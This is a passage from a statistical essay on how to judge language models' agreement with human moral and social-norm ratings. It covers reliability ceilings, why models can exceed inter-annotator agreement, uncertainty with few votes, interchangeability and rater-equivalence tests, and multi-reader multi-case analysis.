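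The bound is the square root of the reliability when the score is a correlation, the reference is a mean rating, the reliability is that of the same mean rather than of one judge, and the judges' errors are independent of one another and of the model's ratings. Changing any of these conditions changes the bound. If researchers report the share of variance explained, the bound is the reliability, here 0.81. The correlation between two panels also equals the reliability, without the square root, so a model can score higher than a second panel of ten people.

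The square root also sets the ceiling too high if the model's answers vary from one run to the next, because the model's own reliability then limits the score too. Researchers who predict brain activity from other brain activity have the same problem, since both of their measurements are noisy. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* therefore takes the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For a language model whose repeated ratings correlate at 0.9, this would lower the ceiling in the example from 0.90 to 0.85.

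Analysts often estimate the reliability by splitting the data. They divide the ten judges into two groups of five and correlate the groups' mean ratings, which here gives 0.68. They then apply the Spearman-Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability for all ten judges, which is 2 × 0.68 / 1.68 = 0.81. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) describe the same procedure for repeated brain scans in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*. They define the ceiling as the expected performance of the true model on noisy test data, assuming unlimited training data. A model trained on a limited number of noisy examples may be unable to reach this ceiling.

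*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports scores for both an ideal model and a typical judge. The researchers asked 304 people in the United States and 16 language models how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given physical attribute, such as a chiseled jawline. People gave each combination of attribute and gender about 17 ratings on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the mean human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.67. On questions about women and non-binary people, the models' correlations centred around the typical rater's or exceeded it.

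Wan and colleagues describe both reference lines as ceilings, and say that models may occasionally exceed them because of sampling noise. That is right for the ideal model, but a model needs no luck to exceed the typical rater. It only has to track the average opinion better than one person does. (Their appendix also names the reliability itself as the upper bound at one point, although the formula that follows correctly takes its square root. The slip is easy to make, and with a reliability of 0.5 it would lower the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.50.)

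### Why agreement between judges is not a ceiling

Many researchers have assumed that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) describe in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* how this assumption led researchers to pay for a new dataset. Models had reached the level of human agreement on ratings of word similarity, so the researchers concluded that the existing datasets could no longer guide progress.

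Richie and colleagues tested the assumption with two simulated annotators. Each item had a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution, and each annotator said "yes" with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of 1,000 training items. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the training labels and compared its predictions with each annotator's test labels. Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 with the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 with each other averaged 0.58. The corresponding kappa values were about 0.35 and 0.16.

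The two annotators followed the same rule, so the simulation could also describe one person labeling the test items twice. How often a person agrees with their own earlier labels therefore doesn't set an upper limit on a model's score either.

Real annotators differ from one another, and real models lack information that people use. In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made one annotator more inclined to say "yes" than the other and varied how consistent both were. They also hid from the model a second number that influenced the annotators, and in half the settings they made the model's answers random too. The model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the model lacked the second number, and in seven of them its answers were also random.

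The model's lead grew when the annotators differed more, because it learned a compromise closer to each annotator than they were to each other. It also kept its lead in what the researchers considered a realistic case, where the annotators differed slightly (their kappa was 0.61) and the model lacked some relevant information.

These simulations are very simple, as Richie and colleagues say, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a supposed upper limit. Human agreement still helps predict how well a model will score. Across the repetitions of the first experiment, the annotators' agreement with each other correlated at 0.48 with the model's agreement with them. This relationship may be why so many people mistook human agreement for a limit.

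### How uncertain the estimates are with few votes

If agreement between judges isn't the ceiling, researchers need to estimate the real one, but with three votes per item they can arrive at almost any estimate. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows this for the task of naming the emotion in a text.

A model can be scored on how well it matches one randomly chosen judge, the majority of the panel, or the whole distribution of answers, and each method has its own ceiling. In the 100-dilemma example, the ceiling is 0.75 for matching a random judge and 0.81 for matching the majority of three judges. If a model scored 0.80 against the majority, comparing that score with the random-judge ceiling of 0.75 would wrongly suggest that it had exceeded the highest possible score.

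For matching a random judge, the lowest possible error on an item is 1 minus the share of people who choose the most popular label. Inoshita also derives a limit from Fano's inequality, a result in information theory that links error to entropy. Entropy, written H, measures how evenly people spread over the labels: it is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1 bit if they divide evenly between two labels. With K labels and an error rate e, the inequality is

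H ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With two labels, the last term is zero and the inequality gives the exact answer. A 60/40 dilemma has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the smallest error rate that satisfies the inequality is 0.4.

With more than two labels, Fano's limit can be much too low. If people divide evenly between two of three labels, even the best model will be wrong half the time, but the inequality only guarantees an error of 0.23. The limit can also be too low if the analyst applies the inequality once to the average entropy. In the 100-dilemma example, this gives 0.20, whereas applying it to each item and averaging the results gives the correct error of 0.25. Inoshita therefore uses the exact error to set the main ceiling, and Fano's limit as a check and as a link to scores based on whole distributions.

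None of these formulas helps much if the vote shares put into them are wrong. In a simulation where the lowest possible error was 0.261, estimates from raw vote shares were too low by an average of 0.072 with three judges and 0.044 with five. (In the 100-dilemma example, they are too low by 0.085 with three judges and 0.052 with five.) NSB, which corrects for small samples, gave estimates that were too high by similar amounts. A method related to BEST, which fits a mixture of several Dirichlet distributions, was nearly right on average, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time with three judges and 89% with five.

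On real data, these differences change the conclusion. Inoshita used GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each, and grouped its labels into seven categories. A small public classifier made errors on 38.8% of the test texts. The estimated unavoidable error was 25.8% using raw vote shares, which would leave plenty of room for improvement, but 39.1% using NSB, which would mean the classifier had already reached the limit.

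Some disagreement may also come from careless annotators rather than real ambiguity. When Inoshita removed an estimate of that noise from the raw vote shares, the unavoidable portion of the classifier's errors fell to 38%. At the other extreme, it was 103%, which is impossible for a true lower limit. Inoshita treats such values as a sign that the ceiling is wrong or that test labels have leaked, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The only claim that held in every variation was that at least about a third of the errors are unavoidable.

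Moral datasets such as *Scruples* also have few votes per item, so a researcher should report a range of ceilings from several methods. An estimate of the ceiling can easily be off by ten points, so it can't support a claim as precise as a model having reached 97% of the ceiling.

### Where ceilings mislead

Even a perfectly estimated ceiling applies only to the population that supplied the judges. Suppose a second community agrees with the forum on the clear dilemmas but leans the other way, 40 to 60, on the split ones. A model that always gave the second community's majority verdict would match the majority of three forum judges on 97.2% of the clear dilemmas and 35.2% of the split ones, or 66% overall. It would score lower than an ordinary forum user, even though it represents the second community perfectly. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for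 another.

Shared bias among the judges is harder to notice, because it makes the reference look more reliable. On a forum, every judge reads only the poster's side of the story, and they may all favour a charming narrator. This bias can't be distinguished statistically from a real difference between dilemmas, so it increases the measured reliability and raises the ceiling. In the example with ten judges, suppose that a third of their shared variance comes from the narrator's charm, and that charm is unrelated to who was in the right. A model that reproduces the bias can still reach a correlation of 0.90, while one that rates only the conduct can reach at most 0.74.

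Expressing a score as a share of the ceiling can also make a model look better than it is, because the share includes matches that could be achieved by chance. The model with 75 matches has reached 93% of the ceiling of 81, but coin tosses would match 50 reference answers, or 62% of the ceiling. The model has covered 25 of the 31 points between coin tosses and the ceiling, or 81%, and only 5 of the 11 points between the outside judge's 70 and the ceiling.

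None of these percentages measures how good the advice is, because models with very different faults can have the same score. One model might give the popular verdict on all 50 clear dilemmas but on only 30 of the 50 split ones, which is little better than chance. Another might give it on all 50 split dilemmas and on 44 of the clear ones. Against a panel of three, each would match 75 reference answers on average, but only the second model would contradict nine out of ten people on six dilemmas.

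## Why a model can agree with people more than people agree with each other

In simulations by Richie and colleagues, a model agreed with annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. A short calculation leads to the same result for a model that always gives the most popular verdict.

Suppose a share *p* of people favours "at fault" on some dilemma and the rest favour "not at fault". The model matches a randomly chosen person with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*), the larger of the two shares. Two randomly chosen people match with probability

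*p* × *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*)

This is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Two people therefore never match more often than the model matches a person. The same argument works for any number of verdicts.

The two probabilities are equal only when everyone agrees or when people split exactly in half. Otherwise the model is ahead by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the share of people who hold the popular view. This averaging advantage is largest, at 12.5 points, on a 75/25 dilemma. In the 100-dilemma example it is 8 points on both kinds of dilemma.

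| | Clear dilemmas | Split dilemmas | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that gives the popular verdict, and a random person | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Two random people | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Two people can disagree because either of them departs from the popular verdict. The model always gives the popular verdict, so it disagrees with a person only when that person departs from it. A person who worked out the popular verdict and reported it instead of their own would also score 0.75.

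The model can exceed the human agreement rate without giving the popular verdict every time. Suppose it gives that verdict on the clear dilemmas and guesses at random on the split ones, which make up half the test. It then matches a random person with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, which is still above the 0.67 for two random people.

For ratings on a scale, analysts often use the squared difference to measure disagreement. Suppose the judges' ratings of a dilemma have a standard deviation of σ, and the model's rating differs from the judges' true mean by *b*.

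| Comparison | Expected squared difference |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 2σ² |
| A judge, and a model that gives the exact mean | σ² |
| A judge, and a model that is off by *b* | σ² + *b*² |

If judges' ratings of a dilemma have standard deviation σ, the expected squared difference between two judges is 2σ², because both deviate from the mean. For a model whose rating is *b* away from the mean, the expected squared difference from a random judge is *b*² + σ², which is smaller than 2σ² whenever *b* is less than σ. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a model could be 1.4 points from the mean on every dilemma and still agree with people more than they agree with each other. Scoring against the mean of *n* other judges doesn't change this condition, because it adds the same term, σ²/*n*, to the expected squared error of both the model and the judge.

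### Closer to the average than any participant

The most striking example is a study of everyday etiquette, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The study combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. It also happened to have 555 participants, all from the United States. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings.

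The researchers described the same scale to language models and asked them to estimate, to two decimals, the average rating that American respondents would give. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. Then they calculated the average distance of each model and each participant from the human mean.

People had to answer in whole numbers and the models didn't, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates.

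| Model | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, rounded | Average error | Average error, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

The paper's summary gives the unrounded 100% for GPT-4.5 but rounded figures for the other three, which makes the gap between them look slightly larger than it is.

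These percentages are less surprising given how much people's ratings varied. The typical standard error of a scenario's mean was 0.32, which with 40 ratings implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, they were on average about 1.6 points from the mean. A model that was off by one point on average would still be much closer to the mean than the average person.

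The 100-dilemma example shows how GPT-4.5 could beat everybody, not just most people. A person gives the popular verdict on 75 dilemmas on average, with a standard deviation of about 4 if departures from the popular view are independent from one dilemma to the next. The most conventional of 555 people would then probably reach about 87. A model that gave the popular verdict on 90 dilemmas would most likely beat all of them, even if its ten departures were all on clear dilemmas, where nine people in ten would disagree with it.

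GPT-4.5 made some errors of that sort. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7, and it rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of reading hymns or scripture, while the models' ratings fit someone absorbed in a book. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because "mumbling" sounds bad in general, even though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

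Although the reference consists of human answers, the scoring favours whoever sets out to give the average, because the researchers asked participants for their own ratings and then scored them on how close they came to an average. A participant who knew the norms perfectly but disliked dogs would lose points on every scenario about bringing one. By contrast, Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, a blog post about the study, writes that "the game is rigged in favor of humans", since the right answers are by definition what humans typically say.

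### Do people report their own view or their estimate of the norm?

Strimling and colleagues knew that the two tasks differed and defended the comparison. They argue that a rating of appropriateness reflects what the rater thinks the shared norm is more than the rater's personal taste. On this view, each participant is estimating the same thing as the model, without being told to. They cite social psychology research, including work on pluralistic ignorance, showing that people try to infer what others think when they make social judgments.

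The defence that judges are describing a shared norm is plausible for belching in church, where most people who answer probably do have the congregation in mind. It is weaker for a dispute between friends, because a judge asked who was in the wrong has no particular reason to report what others would say. It also doesn't explain why two people's reports differ so much if both are describing the same norm, unless many people misjudge it.

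In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked people whether they agreed with short statements and whether they thought most other people would agree. For the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% agreed, but 100% expected most others to agree. So people distinguish their own view from the common one, at least sometimes.

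The researchers also asked 35 language models both questions and scored them the same way as people. One score is the share of 4,407 statements on which the respondent's own view matches the human majority, and the other is the share on which the respondent correctly predicts that majority. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two. More than two thirds of the models scored below the median person. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and did better than 64.5% of the participants.

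A model benefits from averaging only if it tracks the popular view well enough, and many of the 35 models did not. They ranged from a model with 80 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to GPT-5, and the weakest scored 34%. People's scores were slightly inflated because their own votes counted towards the majority, but a scoring method that corrected for this gave similar results.

Strimling's group later compared people with models on the same task, which their first study had not done. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), they asked 320 people and six language models to estimate the average ratings of the 555 scenarios from the first study. The models clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if a behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though the question was about a population average.

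This result is better evidence of skill than the original one. When people give their own ratings, a model can score higher simply because only the model is estimating the average. When everyone estimates the average, participants no longer lose points for having unusual tastes, so the models' lead must come from better information about what people think or from better use of the scale.

Even so, estimating a norm well is different from following it. Häggström makes this point about a passage in which the researchers seemed to treat the two as the same, and he adds that people, too, often know a norm and ignore it. A headline such as Kozminski University's *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?* makes the distinction easy to miss. The news item is about models that rank in the top quarter of human annotators at spotting moral content.

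### Shared errors and mixed panels

The 2026 follow-up also found that the models' errors were similar from one run to the next and even from one model to another, so averaging several models' estimates improved them very little. People's individual estimates were much worse, but their errors differed from person to person, so averaging improved the estimates dramatically. Combinations of people and models did substantially better than either group alone.

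A standard formula shows why. If each of *k* estimates has an error variance of *v*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the error variance of their average is

*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*)

Adding more estimates reduces only the second term, so the error they share remains. In the original study, the correlation between any two of the four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49. A small part of this correlation comes from the reference itself. If the 40 raters of a scenario happened to be unusually tolerant, every model would seem to have underestimated the scenario's rating. With *r* = 0.49, averaging four equally good models reduces the typical error by about 21%, and averaging a thousand would reduce it by 30%. If people's errors were unrelated, averaging 20 people would reduce it by 78%.

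The advantage of mixed groups follows from the same formula. Suppose a model and a crowd have equally large, unrelated errors. Their average then has a typical error 29% smaller than either. Even if the crowd's typical error were 50% larger than the model's, a simple average of the two would have an error about 10% smaller than the model's alone. People who are worse at the task than the model can therefore still improve the result, and a ranking of models against individuals doesn't measure this.

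*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) tested language models on headlines likely to elicit bias and found that simply averaging their answers could make existing biases worse, because the models were too alike. Averaging removes the errors that differ between models, so the errors they share determine the outcome more consistently. Mixed groups of people and models were again more promising. So for moral dilemmas, five models that agree on a verdict provide much less support for it than five people who reached it separately.

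### When the advantage disappears

The condition that *b* must be smaller than σ is easy to meet in the United States, but not everywhere. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies, on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5. They asked four language models to estimate each society's average rating. They also compared each respondent's ratings with the mean of the other respondents from the same society, which avoids the own-vote error.

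| Model | Respondents beaten, average over societies | Lowest and highest society | Correlation with a society's ratings | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 17% to 99% | 0.83 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 4% to 99% | 0.87 | −0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 5% to 94% | 0.86 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 2% to 92% | 0.83 | −0.64 |

The offset is how much more acceptable (or, if negative, less acceptable) the model thought the behaviours than people did. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the same correlation with people's ratings, so they ordered the scenarios about equally well. But GPT-5.4 was stricter by 0.64 points on average, and it beat only 46% of respondents, compared with Claude's 82%. Gemini had the highest correlation of the four and still beat far fewer people than Claude did. How many judges a model beats can thus depend as much on how it uses the scale as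 on what it knows about the norms. (Eriksson and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a ranking of the models' abilities, since the models ran with different reasoning settings.)

The study also shows that a model needs little local knowledge to come closer to a society's average rating than most of its members do. For each scenario, the researchers correlated Claude's estimates with people's ratings across societies, to test whether the estimates tracked where a behaviour is more or less acceptable. The average correlation was only 0.23, and Claude's estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as people's ratings did. Claude was still closer than most people to their own society's average because many judgments of everyday behaviour are common to most societies, and because individuals vary so much around that average.

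### Could a model replace a judge?

Agreeing with people more than individual judges do doesn't show that a model could replace a judge. Statisticians have designed tests for whether it could, but all of them start by comparing the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another, so they also favor a model whose answers are close to the average judgment.

The statistician Nancy Obuchowski developed an interchangeability index for radiology, where a hospital may want to know whether a new kind of image can replace an old one without changing the diagnoses that patients receive. Applied to a model, and in its simplest form, the index is

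agreement between two people − agreement between the model and a person

If the index is 0, replacing one member of a randomly chosen pair of people with the model leaves the pair's rate of agreement unchanged. A positive value means the model disagrees with people more than another person would. The analyst chooses the largest acceptable value in advance, say 0.05, and declares the model interchangeable if the index is below it after allowing for sampling error.

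In the 100-dilemma example, the model that always gives the popular verdict has an index of 0.67 − 0.75 = −0.08. It passes easily, even though it never gives the minority view that 40% of people hold on the 50 split dilemmas. A model that drew each verdict at random, in the same proportions as people, would give the minority view as often as they do, but it would score worse, with an index of exactly 0.

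A model with the opposite fault gives the popular verdict on every clear dilemma and the minority verdict on every split one. It matches a random person with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, which gives it an index of 0.02. It would also pass, given enough judges and dilemmas to measure the index precisely. Two models that give opposite advice on half the dilemmas can therefore both count as interchangeable with people.

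Researchers who use language models to label data have a more recent procedure. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three human judges and 50 to 100 items, and proceed as follows:

1. Leave out one judge. On each item, calculate what share of the remaining judges the model matches, and what share the left-out judge matches.
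2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the left-out judge, and how often the judge does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a cost allowance from the judge's figure, because people are slower and more expensive. Then test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every judge, with a correction for running several tests. The share of judges that the model beats is its winning rate, and a winning rate of at least 0.5 is a pass.

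The allowance is 0.1 when the judges are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts. With this allowance, a model can be somewhat worse than the people it replaces and still pass.

With a panel of three in the 100-dilemma example, the model that always gives the popular verdict does at least as well as the left-out judge on 97% of the dilemmas, and the judge does at least as well as the model on 89%. The exact difference is 0.08, which equals the averaging advantage because, with three judges and two possible verdicts, the test compares the same quantities that make up the interchangeability index. With an allowance of 0.1, the model clears the threshold by almost five standard errors, while a fourth judge from the same population would clear it by only about two.

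Larger panels widen the gap. When many judges remain, a left-out judge who holds the minority view scores lower than the model whether the others are split 90 to 10 or 60 to 40. In the example, the gap would approach 0.25, the average share of people who hold the minority view.

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test gives the majority verdict on every item or, for ratings, the mean. That is a sensible ideal if each item has a right answer that judges sometimes miss. On a divisive dilemma, it means the ideal replacement for a judge never dissents. The researchers recognise this problem and propose a modified version for subjective tasks that takes minority opinions into account.

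They tried the standard test on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to pictures of skin lesions, with six models that were current in 2024. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The test can be easy to pass when people disagree. In one task, which was to choose which of 16 relationships linked two associated words, GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of the word pairs. It still passed, with a winning rate of 0.5, because two annotators agreed with each other on only 33%.

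The winning rate also depends on how many items the judges label. It counts only statistically significant wins, so a good model may fail because there are too few items. With three judges, the rate can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a single judge may decide the result. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) used the test to justify having a language model check answers to questions. Three graduate students labelled 120 items, the allowance was 0.1, and the model beat two of the three. The researchers concluded that its judgments "can be confidently relied on". That may be fair for this task, because the correct answers were known and the students only had to say whether another answer matched them. Three students judging moral dilemmas would be a much weaker basis for such a conclusion, and the result would also depend on which judges and dilemmas were sampled.

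### How many judges is a model worth?

Another approach gives the model a number instead of a pass or fail. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, ask how many people's judgments one would have to combine to do as well as the model. They call this number rater equivalence (formerly survey equivalence).

The analyst sets aside one judge's verdicts as the reference, combines the verdicts of *k* other judges, for instance by majority vote, and records how often the combined verdict matches the reference. The analyst repeats this over many divisions of the judges and averages the results to get an expected score for each *k*. Resnick and colleagues call the plot of these scores against *k* a power curve. The model's rater equivalence is the value of *k* at which the curve reaches the model's score.

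In the 100-dilemma example, the curve rises slowly:

| Judges combined | Match with one further judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.715 |
| 9 | 0.723 |
| 25 | 0.735 |
| Without limit | 0.750 |

An even number of judges does no better than one judge fewer, because coin tosses have to settle the ties. A model that scores 0.715 is equivalent to five judges, and one that scores 0.735 is equivalent to 25. Small differences in score thus become large differences in the number of judges, and near the top of the curve a tiny measurement error can change the answer from 25 to infinity. A poor method of combining the judges' verdicts lowers the curve and makes the model seem equivalent to more judges than it is, so Resnick and colleagues provide a method that is provably the best for one common way of scoring probabilities.

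They also argue that researchers should score a model against one judge at a time and average the results, rather than score it against the panel's majority. If 60% of people would call a post offensive, a model that calls it offensive agrees with 60% of them, but it would get full marks against the majority of a very large panel. When people disagree because their views really differ, the 60% figure better describes how well the model serves them.

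Scoring against single judges instead of a panel can change which model looks better. Two models described earlier each matched a three-judge panel 75 times, but one was reliable on the clear dilemmas and the other on the split ones. Against single judges, the first scores 0.710 and is worth 4.6 judges, while the second scores 0.702 and is worth about three. Scoring against one judge at a time penalises an error more heavily when more people would object to it.

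This argument depends on why the judges disagree. Resnick and colleagues accept that some questions have a right answer that judges perceive imperfectly, as when radiologists look for a tumour. They prove that if the right answer is unavailable and obvious mistakes do as much harm as subtle ones, no finite panel is sure to give the model its true score. They also construct a case where a single judge ranks two models correctly but a panel of three ranks them in the wrong order. Someone who believes that each moral dilemma has one right answer, and that people's votes are only imperfect evidence of it, could face the same problem.

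Applied to the models from this section, the index and the number of judges look like this:

| What the model does | Match with a random person | Interchangeability index | Worth in judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the popular verdict | 0.75 | −0.08 | More than any finite number |
| Popular verdict on clear dilemmas, coin toss on split ones | 0.70 | −0.03 | 2.9 |
| Draws verdicts in the same proportions as people | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
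| Popular verdict on clear dilemmas, minority verdict on split ones | 0.65 | 0.02 | Less than 1 |

On this measure, a model that guesses on every difficult dilemma is equivalent to nearly three people, while the model that reproduces the actual range of opinion is equivalent to one. Only a score based on the whole distribution of views would rank the second model first.

On a split dilemma, a panel of three people returns the minority verdict 35% of the time. If the model that always gives the popular verdict replaces one of them, this falls to 16%, because both remaining people must hold the minority view. If it replaces two, the panel never returns the minority verdict, because the model's two votes are a majority.

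## Comparing one model with a sample of judges on a sample of dilemmas

A win rate describes how a model did against particular judges on particular dilemmas, but researchers usually want to know how it would do against other judges on other dilemmas. The judges and dilemmas are samples of the people who could have taken part and the situations that could have come up, so the result can be misleading if either sample is small.

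*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* compared two readers (the medical term for judges) with three algorithms at detecting bleeding inside the skull on emergency scans. One reader was significantly more sensitive than the algorithm called AI-C (p = 0.039), but the other did not differ significantly from it. With only one reader, the study's conclusion would have depended on which reader it used.

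To put a confidence interval around a benchmark score, researchers often resample the dilemmas. They draw a new set of the same size with replacement, so some dilemmas appear more than once and others not at all. Then they recalculate the score, and repeat the process thousands of times. One Danish ranking of models has such intervals. If the judges stay the same in every repetition, the interval shows only how much the score might vary if the same people judged other dilemmas. It can be very narrow even if a different set of three judges would have reversed the result.

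Medical researchers deal with this problem in multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies, where several readers judge the same cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, distinguish three analyses, depending on whether the readers, the cases or both count as a random sample. Their example uses data from five radiologists who looked for a tear in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculated how many cases a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the scans in the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC measures how well a reader's ratings separate sick from healthy patients, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

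| What counts as a random sample | The result applies to | Cases needed with five readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Other cases, read by the same readers | 126 |
| Readers | The same cases, read by other readers | 166 |
| Both | Other cases, read by other readers | 213 |

The third analysis needs the most data because it allows for variation among both judges and dilemmas. Even then, the result applies only to judges and dilemmas like those in the study.

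### Fully and partly crossed designs

In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every case. This makes good use of the data, because differences in case difficulty affect everyone's score in the same way and partly cancel out when the analyst compares scores. In the MRI example, eight readers who each see both kinds of scan for 134 patients give the same statistical power as 20 readers who each see only one kind for 135 patients.

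The drawback is that each reader has a lot of work to do. A partly crossed study reduces this work by dividing readers and cases into groups, with each reader judging only the cases in their own group. At the extreme, each reader has a separate set of cases. Hillis and Schartz point out that these designs need fewer readings per reader but more cases overall. In medicine, adding cases takes a lot of work because somebody has to establish the correct diagnosis for each. Written dilemmas take little work to add, so partly crossed designs suit moral benchmarks well.

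If the judges' own verdicts supply the reference, every group needs enough judges to form a panel, so a design where each judge has different dilemmas works only if other people supply the reference.

Forum data are also partly crossed, but nobody planned which commenters would judge which posts. The commenters change from post to post, so an analyst can't easily tell whether a post's harsh verdicts come from the poster's behaviour or from harsh commenters.

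### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Nancy Obuchowski, who also developed the interchangeability index, and Howard Rockette published a model for MRMC studies in 1995. It usually compares two or more conditions, such as two kinds of scan. With one condition it reduces to

θ_j = μ + R_j + ε_j

Here θ_j is reader j's figure of merit, for example the share of dilemmas on which a judge matches the reference. The other terms are:

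- μ, the average score in the population of readers.
- R_j, how much better or worse than average reader j is. Its variance, σ_R², measures real differences between readers.
- ε_j, the error that comes from using this particular set of cases, together with the reader's own inconsistency. Its variance is called Var.

Different readers' errors are correlated because the readers all read the same cases. If the set contains many easy cases by chance, everyone's score rises. The covariance between two readers' errors is called Cov2, a name that comes from the larger model, which has three covariances.

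The average score of J readers then has the variance

σ_R² / J + (Var − Cov2) / J + Cov2

Adding readers reduces the first two terms but does not change Cov2, and adding cases reduces the last two terms but does not change σ_R² / J.

Var and Cov2 describe how scores would vary from one set of cases to another, but a study usually has only one set. Analysts therefore often use the jackknife. They leave out one case, recalculate every reader's score, put the case back and leave out the next. If θ_j(k) is reader j's score without case k, and θ_j(•) is the average of these scores over all K cases, the estimated covariance for readers j and j′ is

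(K − 1) / K × Σ_k (θ_j(k) − θ_j(•)) × (θ_j′(k) − θ_j′(•))

as *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists* sets out. Averaging this over all pairs of different readers gives Cov2, and setting j′ = j and averaging over readers gives Var. If the figure of merit is a plain share of matches, the jackknife gives the same result as the ordinary covariance of the matches divided by the number of dilemmas. Its advantage is that it also works for more complicated figures of merit.

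The readers' scores themselves provide the remaining quantity. Their ordinary variance, written MS for mean square, contains both σ_R² and Var − Cov2, so the standard error of the average score is √(MS / J + Cov2). To turn this into a confidence interval, the analyst needs the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information supports the standard error. *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* gives a formula by the statistician Stephen Hillis:

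df = (J − 1) × ((MS + J × Cov2) / MS)²

If Cov2 is zero, the degrees of freedom are J − 1, as in an ordinary t-test on J scores. If Cov2 is large, most of the uncertainty comes from the cases, which are numerous, and the degrees of freedom rise. The original method for comparing two conditions used fewer degrees of freedom, and in one simulation of 2,000 trials with no true difference, it never gave a significant result. A valid test at the 5% level would have given about 100. With Hillis's formula, the false positive rate did reach 5%.

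### Nine radiologists and one algorithm

An algorithm that works alone doesn't fit this model directly, because it is a single reader and not a sample from a population of algorithms. Chakraborty, in *Standalone CAD*, solves this by subtracting the algorithm's figure of merit, θ_0, from each reader's:

ψ_j = θ_j − θ_0

The differences then follow the same model as before, with the average difference Δ in place of μ:

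ψ_j = Δ + R_j + ε_j

The analyst estimates Var and Cov2 from the differences and tests whether Δ is zero.

Chakraborty applies this to mammography data similar to those in a 2013 study by Rianne Hupse and colleagues. Nine radiologists and an algorithm for computer-aided detection (CAD) examined 200 cases, 80 of which had a malignant mass. They rated how suspicious each case was from 0 to 100 and marked the most suspicious spot. The figure of merit is the share of masses located correctly at the rating threshold where 20% of healthy cases would raise a false alarm.

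The algorithm scored 0.592. The nine radiologists scored between 0.650 and 0.806, with an average of 0.710, so they led by an average of 0.119. The variance of their scores is 0.00281, and Cov2 for the differences is 0.00307.

Hupse and colleagues used a t-test that treats the cases as fixed. Its standard error is √(0.00281 / 9) = 0.018. Treating the cases as random raises the standard error to √(0.00281 / 9 + 0.00307) = 0.058.

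| | Cases fixed | Cases random |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| Degrees of freedom | 8 | 937 |
| 95% interval for the radiologists' lead | 0.078 to 0.159 | 0.004 to 0.233 |
| p | 0.00015 | 0.04 |

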